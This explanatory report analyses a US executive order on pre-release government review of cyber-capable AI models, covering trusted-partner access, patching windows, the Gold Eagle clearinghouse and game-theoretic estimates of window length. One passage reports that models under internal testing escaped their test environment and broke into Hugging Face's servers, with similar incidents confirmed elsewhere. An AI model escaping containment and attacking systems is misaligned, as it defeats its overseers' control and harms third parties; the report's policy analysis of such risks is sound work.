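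Nguyen considers the threshold both the most important part of the order and the hardest to get right. A model that seems unremarkable when tested alone may become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to other software and gives it access to real systems. A threshold that is too narrow will exempt dangerous models from review, while one that is too broad will require more reviews than the few qualified people can do.

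The tests could also benefit the government, including the NSA, even if no hospital patched anything. Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council expects that measuring how well successive models can carry out cyberattacks will give the United States an intelligence advantage and influence its offensive doctrine as well as its defences.

### Who gets the 30 days?

Section 3(b) of the order told agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help the government choose trusted partners to receive the model early. The government gets this access "before they [the developers] plan to release such models to other trusted partners". A developer could offer less than 30 days, such as five.

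Much of the coverage missed this sequence. O'Brien, WIRED and the Atlantic Council described a review of up to a month, or of 30 days, before public release, a mistake that Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues note in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the public may wait more than 30 days because the partners usually get their time after the government does.

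If *g* is the number of days for which only the government has the model, and *p* is the number of days between the partners' access and public release, then

total delay = *g* + *p*.

The order limits *g* to 30 days but does not set *p*, the patching window for any operator or vendor among the partners. The cut from 90 days to 30 therefore did not directly shorten that window, and could lengthen it. If a developer will hold a model back for 60 days in total, a 30-day review leaves 30 days for partners, while a 60-day review leaves none.

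A longer review would have given officials more time to find flaws and report them to vendors before any outsider had the model. But the order doesn't require officials to use their access this way. It also puts that access under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, which might restrict what officials could tell a vendor.

Suppose a developer finishes a model called Heron at the end of 2026 and follows the whole process.

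| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the order provides |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer asks whether Heron is a covered model | No deadline for the answer |
| 20 January | The NSA director decides that it is | A classified threshold |
| 1 February | Federal agencies get Heron | Up to 30 days of access |
| 3 March | Trusted partners get Heron | No selection criteria and no length of access |
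| 14 April | The public gets Heron | No required date |

The partners have a patching window of 42 days. One of them, the pump manufacturer, finds the missing length check on 10 March and sends out a tested patch on 2 April. The rural hospital is not a partner, but it has 12 days to install the patch before the public can use Heron.

If the developer releases Heron on 17 March instead, the partners get 14 days. The public then has the model for 16 days before the hospital can get a patch. The order allows both timetables. The developer could also release Heron on 4 March, giving partners a single day, or restrict it to them indefinitely, as Just Security warns.

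The rural hospital would have no grounds to complain about being excluded. The order does not define "trusted partner". It says early access should "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", a goal that could justify choosing a cloud company as easily as a hospital. Section 5(c) also says the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government in court.

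The order also places no explicit duty on partners to repair flaws or report them to others. A large hospital chain could use Heron to find the missing check, isolate its own pharmacy systems and tell nobody. An access agreement could prevent this by requiring partners to report flaws to the vendor. WSGR Data Advisor expects partners may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep working with the government, so a small operator might need legal advice before accepting a place.

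### How voluntary is it?

Section 3(c) bars the use of section 3 to require a licence or any other permission to release a model. This conceded less than it might seem to, because the administration, according to Just Security, could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Hayes and colleagues find that the order sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part and gives no power to delay or block a release.

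Supporters expect developers to take part anyway. Ferren thinks they will probably want to avoid stricter rules later. Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology adds that a company that takes part gains useful relationships with officials and can distinguish itself from rivals that refuse review. She also thinks it helps if several companies join, because none of them then has to wait alone. Kit Conklin of the Atlantic Council considers the voluntary approach far better than broad licensing, which could slow American companies in competing with China.

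CSIS doubted that the order would change much, because the main developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models. Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council thought the order's dependence on companies' goodwill was a larger weakness, since a developer might rush a model to market without waiting for the government, especially if a rival was about to release something similar.

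Other critics feared that the scheme would give the government too much power. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported the order overall but told O'Brien that officials could "weaponize" the NSA's discretion against companies they were fighting with, such as Anthropic. *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, from CEI, another free-market group, raised similar concerns about the choice of trusted partners. Hayes and colleagues point out that the government can also put pressure on companies less openly, because it is a major customer for many of these models.

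The government soon used a power that section 3(c) does not limit. On 12 June the Commerce Department invoked export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by disabling the models for everyone. This also cut off anyone using them for defence. The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States Government adopted export control directive to suspend access*.

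While the directive was still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company described its participation as voluntary. But the order's framework did not exist yet, and *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* says that working with the government "doesn't seem all that voluntary".

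Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. The White House rejected this kind of description. When OpenAI announced that the public would get GPT-5.6 on 9 July, an official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). The official was right about the order itself, but OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion, because it had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market.

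The limited release of GPT-5.6 lasted only 13 days, and neither OpenAI nor the government announced any priority for hospitals or utilities. OpenAI complained that this kind of process kept its best tools from "cyber defenders", among others. Government pressure can therefore make a developer delay a wider release without giving operators useful time to patch their systems.

Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that by September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling the voluntary review of the company's next model, Astra, a "productive process". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised its framework in August but had not published it, so operators could not check whether it gave them a firmer claim to early access than the order had.

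## How have governments used advance notice since the order?

Since June 2026 the US government has seen several powerful models before the public did, but it has given hospitals, banks and utilities little of that head start. The clearest exception came in late June, when officials let more than 100 organisations use Claude Mythos 5 about four days before lifting their own restrictions on it. Officials finished the order's voluntary framework by 1 August and have kept it secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any operator has received a model through it. The order's clearinghouse for software flaws opened in July under the name Gold Eagle.

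### Four days in June

The Commerce Department's export-control directive of 12 June led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and nobody had used this legal authority to control access to an AI model before. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, is suing four agencies for records about their AI policy, so this is a plaintiff's account.

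The department partly lifted its controls on 26 June. Nordqvist (2026), in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*, reported that Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 for "trusted" American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. More than 100 companies and institutions, many of them Fortune 500 firms, were due to get access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" on the risks. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, expected Anthropic to reactivate both models for their respective users.

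For those four days, operators and their defenders had a powerful model that the government was still keeping from others. But this was hardly a pre-release patching window, because the public had used Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, before the directive. Defenders also lost more time with Mythos 5 under the directive than they gained from the exception. Organisations on the list lost access for 14 days and then had it for four days before the controls ended, while defenders not on the list lost it for at least 18 days.

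The administration did not explain how it chose the organisations. Mythos 5 was already available to vetted defenders through Project Glasswing, so the list may have consisted largely of existing members regaining access they had lost. The phrase "operate or defend" covers security firms as well as hospitals. A rural hospital could have benefited if its security supplier was on the list, but it could not find out because the government published no names.

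Four days would have been enough to look for badly configured servers. The pump manufacturer might also have found the missing length check in that time, but it could not have validated a patch and got it to the wards.

### What is in the August framework?

The order gave officials until 1 August to agree on a voluntary process with AI developers. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline, but it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that the framework was supposed to set out how officials must protect a model from leaks, hackers and dishonest staff during their 30 days of access, and which trusted partners also get early access.

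The choice of partners matters most to operators, and the government has disclosed nothing about it. After officials briefed companies on 4 August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was still unclear who the partners would be or whether any foreign government would qualify. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not reply.

Reports conflict on how much the companies had seen beforehand. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The news site Semafor reported on the day of the briefing that those three companies and Meta had yet to see the details. Both accounts could be true if the companies had commented on an early version but not seen the final one. There may also have been no final version yet. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described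 the meeting as a review of the current draft and could not establish whether the text was final.

According to Forlini's sources, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies were present. None of the companies she named runs a hospital or a utility, although Microsoft supplies software to many organizations that do.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports a few leaked terms of the policy. Three people familiar with it said it would focus on the most capable American models and exempt open-weight ones. Operators would therefore get no warning under the policy before an open-weight model is released, and its developer cannot withdraw it afterward.

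The White House has given no real reason for keeping the framework secret. The order requires officials to classify the tests of hacking ability, but not the framework. An official acknowledged the difference but told Axios that this did not mean the administration was "going to broadcast" unclassified material. Secrecy about the tests has a clear purpose, but it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how a water utility applies to be a trusted partner.

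Secrecy may also reduce how many models the framework covers. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. If a developer stays out, operators lose any notice the process would have given them about its models.

Operators may also have lost a public source of information. The Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had been publishing reports on the models it reviewed, which could have helped a hospital's security chief decide what to protect first. Officials told the center to pause the reports while the administration carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

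### Has any model gone through it?

Government reviews of unreleased models began before the framework existed. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that by late June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models, and the White House was pressing Meta to do the same. Semafor expected the framework to resemble these reviews, so it is difficult for outsiders to tell whether a particular review took place under the framework or an earlier arrangement.

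Four cases since the order are public:

| Model | What the government did | Early access for operators |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Imposed export controls from 12 to 30 June | More than 100 organisations that run or defend infrastructure, from 26 June |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited release, which lasted from 26 June to 9 July | A small group of customers, with no announced priority for operators |
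| Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Got the model before release, as Google announced on 21 July | No operator named |
| OpenAI's Astra | Reviewed the model before release | No operator named |

Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI made a private agreement with the government to limit its models to partners the government had vetted. OpenAI did share its GPT-5.6 customers' names with the government, but the public evidence does not settle whether officials chose those customers.

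Astra is the most likely of the four to have gone through the August framework, because OpenAI released it after officials had finished the text. But the dates leave little time for patching before release. OpenAI had released Astra by 9 September, 36 days after the White House briefed companies. If the review began on the day of the briefing and lasted the full 30 days, trusted partners had early access for at most six days. They could have had longer if the review started earlier or if OpenAI gave officials less time with the model. Neither OpenAI nor the government has named an operator that received Astra early through the framework.

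Advance notice tied to a release date also doesn't warn companies of attacks during testing. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Protect Democracy, about 700 AI agents took part. Notice of a public release would not have warned Hugging Face, because the attack happened before any release. Forlini reported that Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents of its own. Protect Democracy adds that outside researchers can't find out whether the government's review tests for this kind of escape.

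### The campaign to publish the framework

On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies for the framework's text, the names of the companies taking part, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the scheme. It also asked for the criteria for granting or refusing access to models, which an operator would need in order to apply. It did not ask for the classified tests or thresholds. When the agencies produced nothing, it sued on 1 September and asked the court to speed up the release of the records, arguing that new models were coming out every few weeks under rules nobody could check.

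The first records arrived within about two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out, that showed little except that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

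Outside the courts, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked President Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which favours small government, to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that officials might have good reason to withhold some passages, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Their main concerns were public accountability and the advantage that secrecy gives the largest AI companies. They did not discuss the position of infrastructure operators.

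Protect Democracy raised a related problem, which is that customers have no way of knowing whether their suppliers have privileged access to a model. A hospital could ask the pump manufacturer, but the manufacturer may have signed a nondisclosure agreement. If the hospital knew the manufacturer had access, it could reserve staff and maintenance hours for the patches likely to follow; otherwise, it could plan to isolate the pharmacy program before the model's release.

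### Gold Eagle

The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline for forming a clearinghouse. It may have been working before then, since the announcement described it as already receiving and ranking flaws from several industries. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) lists the participants as the White House, CISA, the Treasury, the Defense Department, and open-source organisations and infrastructure providers that the government did not name. Gold Eagle coordinates their work and mostly does not order companies to fix flaws.

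SC Media expected Anthropic to take part because the company had promised federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence (information about what attackers are doing). Such information could be useful even if no one shared a model. For example, if Anthropic saw criminals using AI to attack a particular kind of pharmacy software, Gold Eagle could warn the vendor and the hospitals that use it, though only after the attacks had begun.

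At the launch, the administration had not announced which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how the work would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Protecting the data is urgent because a central list of serious unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to an attacker.

Hsiao (2026), in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap*, reported that analysts were more concerned about whether Gold Eagle could get flaws fixed than whether it could find them. They are right, because open-source maintainers already have far more reports than they can patch, and sending them more would not help. A clearinghouse could save them some time by removing duplicates, but to fix many more flaws it would need engineers to write patches, and the order provided no new money.

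Gold Eagle may be most useful for ranking flaws. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch or work around first. A hospital with two people in its IT department cannot test hundreds of patches at once, so a short, reliable list of the flaws that threaten patients would help it more than early access to a model. However, the government has not explained how small operators that are not participants would get the list.

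There is little public evidence of what Gold Eagle has done. When Protect Democracy sued in September, it said a short press release was the only visible sign of the programme. Japan's much smaller scheme for warning infrastructure operators publishes how many notices it sends and to which sectors. Similar figures for Gold Eagle would show whether hospitals and water utilities were getting anything from it.

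### What Congress has done

Gold Eagle depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress keeps renewing for short periods. The law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats and flaws. Without it, a medical pump manufacturer might hesitate to report an unpatched flaw in its product, since a patient's lawyer could later use the report as evidence that the company knew about the flaw. At the launch of Gold Eagle, a senior official acknowledged that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the protections expire.

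The legal protections for sharing information had already lapsed once, for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. Congress then extended them twice, most recently to 30 September 2026. On 8 August the Senate passed a temporary spending bill that would extend them to 11 December, while the House passed a bill that did not extend them. The two chambers had not reconciled their bills when Protect Democracy filed its complaint. Even the Senate's bill would have given operators little more than two extra months, which is a poor basis for joining a programme that needs their lawyers' approval. Protect Democracy also points out that the law protects only the sharing of information and does not authorise the clearinghouse.

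In August, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) gave the administration 30 days to explain its standards for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and to identify the legal powers it planned to use. They asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. That format would let operators plan around published standards without seeing the secret tests.

In a letter on coordinating the response to AI-discovered flaws, members of the U.S. House of Representatives consider how to keep the wrong people from getting access meant for defenders. They cite an April White House memorandum warning that organisations based mainly in China were using proxy accounts to copy the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. The members want any scheme for giving defenders access to include identity checks, monitoring that respects privacy and a quick way to cut off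 an account. These conditions are sensible, but each gives a small operator more to do. A hospital would have to know which staff and contractors were using its account, and it could lose access to the model during a repair if the developer mistook unusual activity for theft.

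## How long would a window have to be?

The most detailed attempt to calculate a good length for a patching window produces a figure of about 12 weeks when there is one flaw to fix and 24 weeks when there are two. By the same calculation, a 30-day window would nearly always end before the patch was out. These figures depend on guesses about speeds and the downsides of delay, and they assume that attackers can't get a comparable AI model elsewhere. If they can, a long window protects people less than its length suggests, while the downsides of delay keep growing.

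### Why disclosure deadlines are neither zero nor endless

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) is an economic analysis of this problem for single flaws. In its model, a coordinator such as CERT/CC decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor decides when to release the patch.

Suppose the coordinator has just told the pump manufacturer about the missing length check. If the coordinator publishes the flaw the same day, criminals can attack every hospital that uses the program before the manufacturer has started on a patch. If the coordinator promises never to publish, the manufacturer has too little reason to hurry, because it pays for the engineers while hospitals and patients suffer most of the harm from an attack. Criminals may find the flaw themselves in the meantime. The best deadline therefore gives the manufacturer enough time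 to write a patch but is short enough to make it start.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions under which such deadlines work. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the vendor must be able to patch it before attackers find it, and users must be able to install the published patch before attackers can turn it into an exploit. AI weakens all three conditions. The paper therefore asks how long a developer should let defenders use a new AI model before attackers can get it.

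### A race in weekly rounds

The paper's answer comes from a game with three players. The developer moves first and commits to a window of *W* rounds, during which only the defender has the new AI model. *W* can be zero, which means releasing the model to everyone at the same time. The developer can also withhold the model from both sides, which the paper calls an embargo.

The defender and the attacker then race over the same flaws. In each round, each attempts one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack in every remaining round. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also build an exploit from it without having found the flaw.

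Each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, which depends on the step and the player's AI model. A player who fails can try again in the next round. Shipping a finished patch always works the first time. An attack does one unit of damage if no system has the patch, and proportionally less as users install it. Users install the patch at a steady rate over the nine rounds after it ships.

Landolt and colleagues solved this race backwards, starting from the last of its 48 rounds and finding each side's best move given what would follow. They did this for every possible window and chose the one with the highest payoff for the developer:

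payoff = defender welfare − *c* × *W*.

Defender welfare is the sum of the damage from attacks and a small penalty for each step the defender takes, written as a negative number. The penalty for withholding the AI model for one round is *c*, which the researchers set at 0.05.

The probabilities for the last upgrade they studied, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, are as follows.

| Chance of success in one round | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
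|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Build an exploit from a published patch | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step that succeeds with probability *p* in each round takes 1/*p* rounds on average. For a single flaw, the average times to a shipped patch or a working exploit are therefore

defender with Mythos Preview: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 rounds,

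attacker with Mythos Preview: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 rounds,

attacker with Opus 4.6: 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7 rounds.

Each round represents seven days. The defender ships a patch after about 71 days, and an attacker with the same AI model has an exploit after about 50. An attacker with only the older model needs about 82 days, so the defender finishes about 11 days ahead.

Giving both sides a better AI model does not help the defender. If both used Opus 4.6, the patch would take about 92 days and the exploit 82, so the attacker would be 10 days ahead. With Mythos Preview, both would work faster, but the attacker's lead would double to about three weeks because the defender has more steps to complete. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in place.

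A defender who ships the patch first is still exposed, because installation takes another 63 days. When the attacker with the older model finishes on day 82, only about a sixth of systems have the patch, and the last hospital installs it around day 134. The head start reduces the harm mainly by removing the three weeks in which the attacker could strike before any system had the patch.

### What 30 days would achieve

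Suppose a developer gave defenders about 30 days, the limit the US executive order sets for the government's own review. The attacker would work with Opus 4.6 for four rounds and then switch to Mythos Preview. The patch ships after 71 days on average in every case. For a single flaw, the probabilities above give these results.

| Length of window | Average time to a working exploit | Chance that the patch ships before the window ends |
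|---|---|---|
| None | 50 days | None |
| 4 rounds (28 days) | 59 days | 4% |
| 12 rounds (84 days) | 73 days | 75% |
| 24 rounds (168 days) | 80 days | 99% |

A four-week window delays the average exploit by nine days, which is useful but still leaves the attacker ahead. At 12 weeks the two sides finish at almost the same time. More weeks add little, because most attackers who would find the flaw with the older model have already found it by then.

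The full game gives similar lengths. For the upgrade to Mythos Preview, the best window with one flaw had a median of 12 rounds and fell between 9 and 15 in most simulations. With two flaws it was 24 rounds, or 168 days. The window doubles because the defender can take only one step per round, so two patches take about 20 rounds, while the attacker needs only one exploit to start doing damage.

The two-flaw case also shows why the window should end. Compared with immediate public release, a 24-round window improved defender welfare by 3.48 units before subtracting a delay penalty of 24 × 0.05 = 1.20, for a net gain of 2.28. Keeping the attacker on the older AI model throughout would have improved welfare by about 3.75 before any penalty. Another 24 rounds could therefore add at most about 0.27 units, but would add another 1.20 to the penalty.

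Even the best window cut the frequency of attacks by only about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27, so a hospital would still need backups and a way to run its wards without computers.

### Where the numbers could be wrong

Landolt and colleagues had no direct measurements of how quickly people with each AI model find, exploit or repair flaws, so they used one language model, GPT-5.1, to simulate a panel of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert read benchmark results and the developers' own safety reports, then estimated the chance that a step would succeed in one round.

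The researchers tested how much the panel's disagreements mattered by drawing new probabilities from the range of its answers, 150 times for each of four successive upgrades. A pre-release window of some length was best in 80 to 95 per cent of draws, with the highest share for the upgrade to Mythos Preview. This is fair evidence that the preference for a window doesn't depend on one exact set of guesses. But the panel consisted of five roles played by the same language model, so its members can easily share a mistake, and redrawing from their answers would not reveal it.

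There are signs of at least two such mistakes, with opposite effects. The overall pace looks too slow. In the game, an attacker with Mythos Preview needs more than three weeks on average to turn a published patch into an exploit, whereas Anthropic's researchers had the model do this for a Linux flaw in under a day. The weekly rounds also mean that a defender who succeeds at every step the first time still needs four rounds, or 28 days, so a 30-day window is almost guaranteed to look inadequate. If both sides worked twice as fast, the average patch would ship after about 36 days.

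On the other hand, the panel probably overestimated how much AI helps with repairs. It gave a defender with Mythos Preview the same chance of writing a patch in a week as of finding the flaw. According to a Lawfare article, leading AI models were much better at speeding up discovery than patch development, and Anthropic's backlog of thousands of unpatched open-source flaws supports this. The game's results are most sensitive to the speed of writing and testing patches, so if these steps are slower than the panel assumed, defenders need a longer window.

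The installation time also looks too short. Landolt and colleagues assume that every system has the patch within 63 days of its release, but they took that number from a security firm's figure for the average time software companies need to fix a flaw. If installation proceeds steadily and ends on day 63, the average system gets the patch after about 32 days. For the average to be 63 days, installation would have to continue until around day 126.

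The value used for the cost of delay is a choice, as the paper acknowledges. At 0.05, withholding the AI model for a week costs a twentieth as much as a week of attacks through one completely unpatched flaw. If a developer and its customers lost $100 million a week by waiting, those attacks would have to cost $2 billion a week for 0.05 to be right. That figure may be reasonable for a flaw in Windows, but it is far too high for one in a program that a few dozen hospitals use. The best window shrinks as the cost of delay rises, and beyond a certain point the developer does best to release the AI model immediately.

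Other simplifications are easier to justify. The defender can see how far the attacker has got, which no real vendor can, so the game makes defence look easier than it is. The attacker cares only about doing damage and ignores the expense of attacking, which makes the harm look worse than it would be. Landolt and colleagues argue that neither assumption changes their main finding that defenders benefit from having a better AI model than attackers and gain almost nothing when both sides improve together.

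The game's use of a single defender who handles at most three flaws is harder to justify. In practice thousands of vendors work in parallel, which shortens the time needed, but some face hundreds of reports at once, and many have no early access. The defender in the game also works as fast as it can whatever the deadline, whereas a real vendor with 24 weeks might spend the first 12 on something else. The game therefore leaves out deadline pressure, which is central to Arora and colleagues' analysis.

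The game also covers only one release. Mythos Preview arrived about two months after Opus 4.6. If developers kept up that pace and gave every AI model a 24-week window, two or three unreleased models would be waiting at any time, and vendors would be patching the flaws they had all found. Landolt and colleagues reasonably say their method identifies "an optimal release strategy, not a precise duration".

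### When attackers have another model

Throughout the window, the attacker in the game has nothing better than the previous AI model. Real attackers might steal the new one, use a competitor's, or download a similar one from China. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds this possibility. A window gives defenders a real head start only if they have protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. The chance of this is

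μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. The first part is the chance that defenders would win if the window never closed. The second is the chance that one side finishes before it does.

In Commey's example of a nearly useless window, defenders need an average of two years (μ = 0.5) and attackers three months (λ = 4). A one-year window gives defenders an 11 per cent chance of a head start. A longer window would hardly help, because the chance can never exceed one in nine.

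The best public evidence on substitutes comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute. It compared two Chinese open-weight models with closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. On the short tasks, the stronger of the two, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the simulated networks it matched one released just under seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

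A 168-day window lasts about five and a half months, in the middle of the four-to-seven-month range. By the end of it, attackers might have a comparable AI model that nobody can take away from them. The table applies Commey's formula to windows of several lengths, using the paper's illustrative figure that defenders need about 21 weeks on average. Attackers take slightly over a year to find a substitute in the middle column, as in Commey's main scenario, and five and a half months in the last column.

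| Length of window | Chance of a head start, slow substitutes | Chance of a head start, fast substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 18% | 17% |
| 90 days | 42% | 37% |
| 168 days | 58% | 47% |
| 1 year | 70% | 53% |

Substitutes for the unreleased model hardly affect a 30-day window, because few attackers find one that quickly. The main limit on such a short window is how slowly defenders work. Substitutes matter a great deal over a year, and if attackers find them quickly, the second half of the year adds very little.

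The last column is only an illustration. Commey warns that the time between two releases is different from the time an attacker needs to get and use a substitute. For example, Moonshot opened Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to online users on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, but it recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised processors, which few criminals own. The British and American governments tested Kimi K3 together, through UK AISI and CAISI, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. AISI also cautions that the gap it measured does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made.

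Domestic competitors can also shorten the head start. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos Preview on tests of hacking ability. If one developer withholds its AI model for 24 weeks and another releases a similar model in week four, only the second developer's safeguards can keep attackers from using the capability from then on.

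Commey also compared a window with other policies, including permanent restriction and the immediate release of open weights with or without safeguards. The main scenario favours a window of 1.72 years, but this is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, and Commey says that nobody should treat it as a recommendation. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, a window was the best policy in 31 per cent and immediate open release with safeguards in 44 per cent. These results make Landolt and colleagues' 80 to 95 per cent look much less secure. The papers address different questions, since Commey's windows all end with the developer publishing the weights, but the contrast shows how much the case for a window depends on what else a developer could do.

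### Is 30 days too short?

Supporters of a longer period objected when the White House cut the government's review from 90 days to 30. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026) said the smaller order raised doubts about whether the government was doing enough to keep up, and warned against mistaking a voluntary 30-day arrangement for lasting readiness. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, pointed out that nobody knows what happens if officials don't finish testing within the 30 days.

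These complaints are about the government's time, but they apply more strongly to vendors and operators, who have to repair systems as well as test them. Both calculations support the complaint. In the game, a defender has almost no chance of shipping a patch within four weeks, and by Commey's formula a 30-day window has less than a one-in-five chance of producing a head start. Even if real vendors work twice as fast as the defender in the game, the average patch would still miss the deadline, and hospitals would not have begun to install it.

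The best argument against a longer window is that extra days help little if operators cannot use them. Ferren, writing about the signed order, observes that finding flaws is often the easy part for defenders and that nobody has solved the problem of patching consistently, particularly in open-source projects and poorly funded services such as water treatment. Many of these operators are in more danger from neglecting basic security than from anything an AI model might discover. Ransomware gangs may also find it cheaper to buy stolen passwords than to develop new exploits. A water utility that has ignored last year's patches will probably ignore new ones too, whether the window lasts 30 days or 90.

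Commey's formula gives this reply some support. When attackers find substitutes quickly, tripling a 30-day window raises the chance of a head start from 17 to 37 per cent. Keeping the window at 30 days but doubling the speed at which defenders put protection in place raises it to 31 per cent. The second approach gets most of the benefit without delaying anyone. But somebody has to pay for the engineers, and hiring and training people takes much longer than extending a window, which a developer can do overnight, so more time may be the only help available when a dangerous AI model is nearly ready.

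A window too short for most patches can also do some good. Vendors can fix the few flaws that would cause the most harm, and operators can isolate systems they can't yet repair. The formulas leave out this partial benefit because they treat protection as either complete or absent. This is a good argument against dismissing 30 days as worthless, but it doesn't show that 30 days is enough.

### Is any delay too long?

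The most influential objection to a long window is that it could shrink America's lead over China. This concern led Trump to postpone the May order. IAPS estimates that Chinese AI models are three to seven months behind American ones, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* gives a range of three to eight months. Measured by release dates, a 30-day delay would use up between an eighth and a third of the lead, and a 168-day delay could use up all of it.

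A release date is a poor measure of who is ahead. A developer that holds an AI model back from the public can still use it to build the next one, and can let its partners use it. A Chinese laboratory gains nothing technically from the wait, and may lose something, because it can't copy the abilities of a model it can't access. The objection that delay helps China is stronger when it concerns customers. A foreign company choosing an AI supplier may pick the Chinese product if the better American one isn't on sale, and may not switch later.

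Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, makes the financial version of the argument in an essay that Willison (2026) quotes. He writes that AI companies have to recover their costs in the few months when a new model is among the best available. Competitors then catch up and profit margins fall, so "every week of delay" cuts into that period. He adds that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve the 100 or so companies the government might allow to use a model.

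Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI model stays ahead of its rivals for four months. A company that waits 30 days while its competitors do not loses a quarter of that lead, which is its most profitable period. If every company waits 30 days, rival models arrive later too, and most of the loss disappears. Ball's argument is therefore strong against a window that a single company adopts voluntarily, but weaker against a common rule, except where foreign competitors ignore it. Ball does not oppose early access in general, and in *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed a voluntary route to testing AI models before release, using powers that federal agencies already had.

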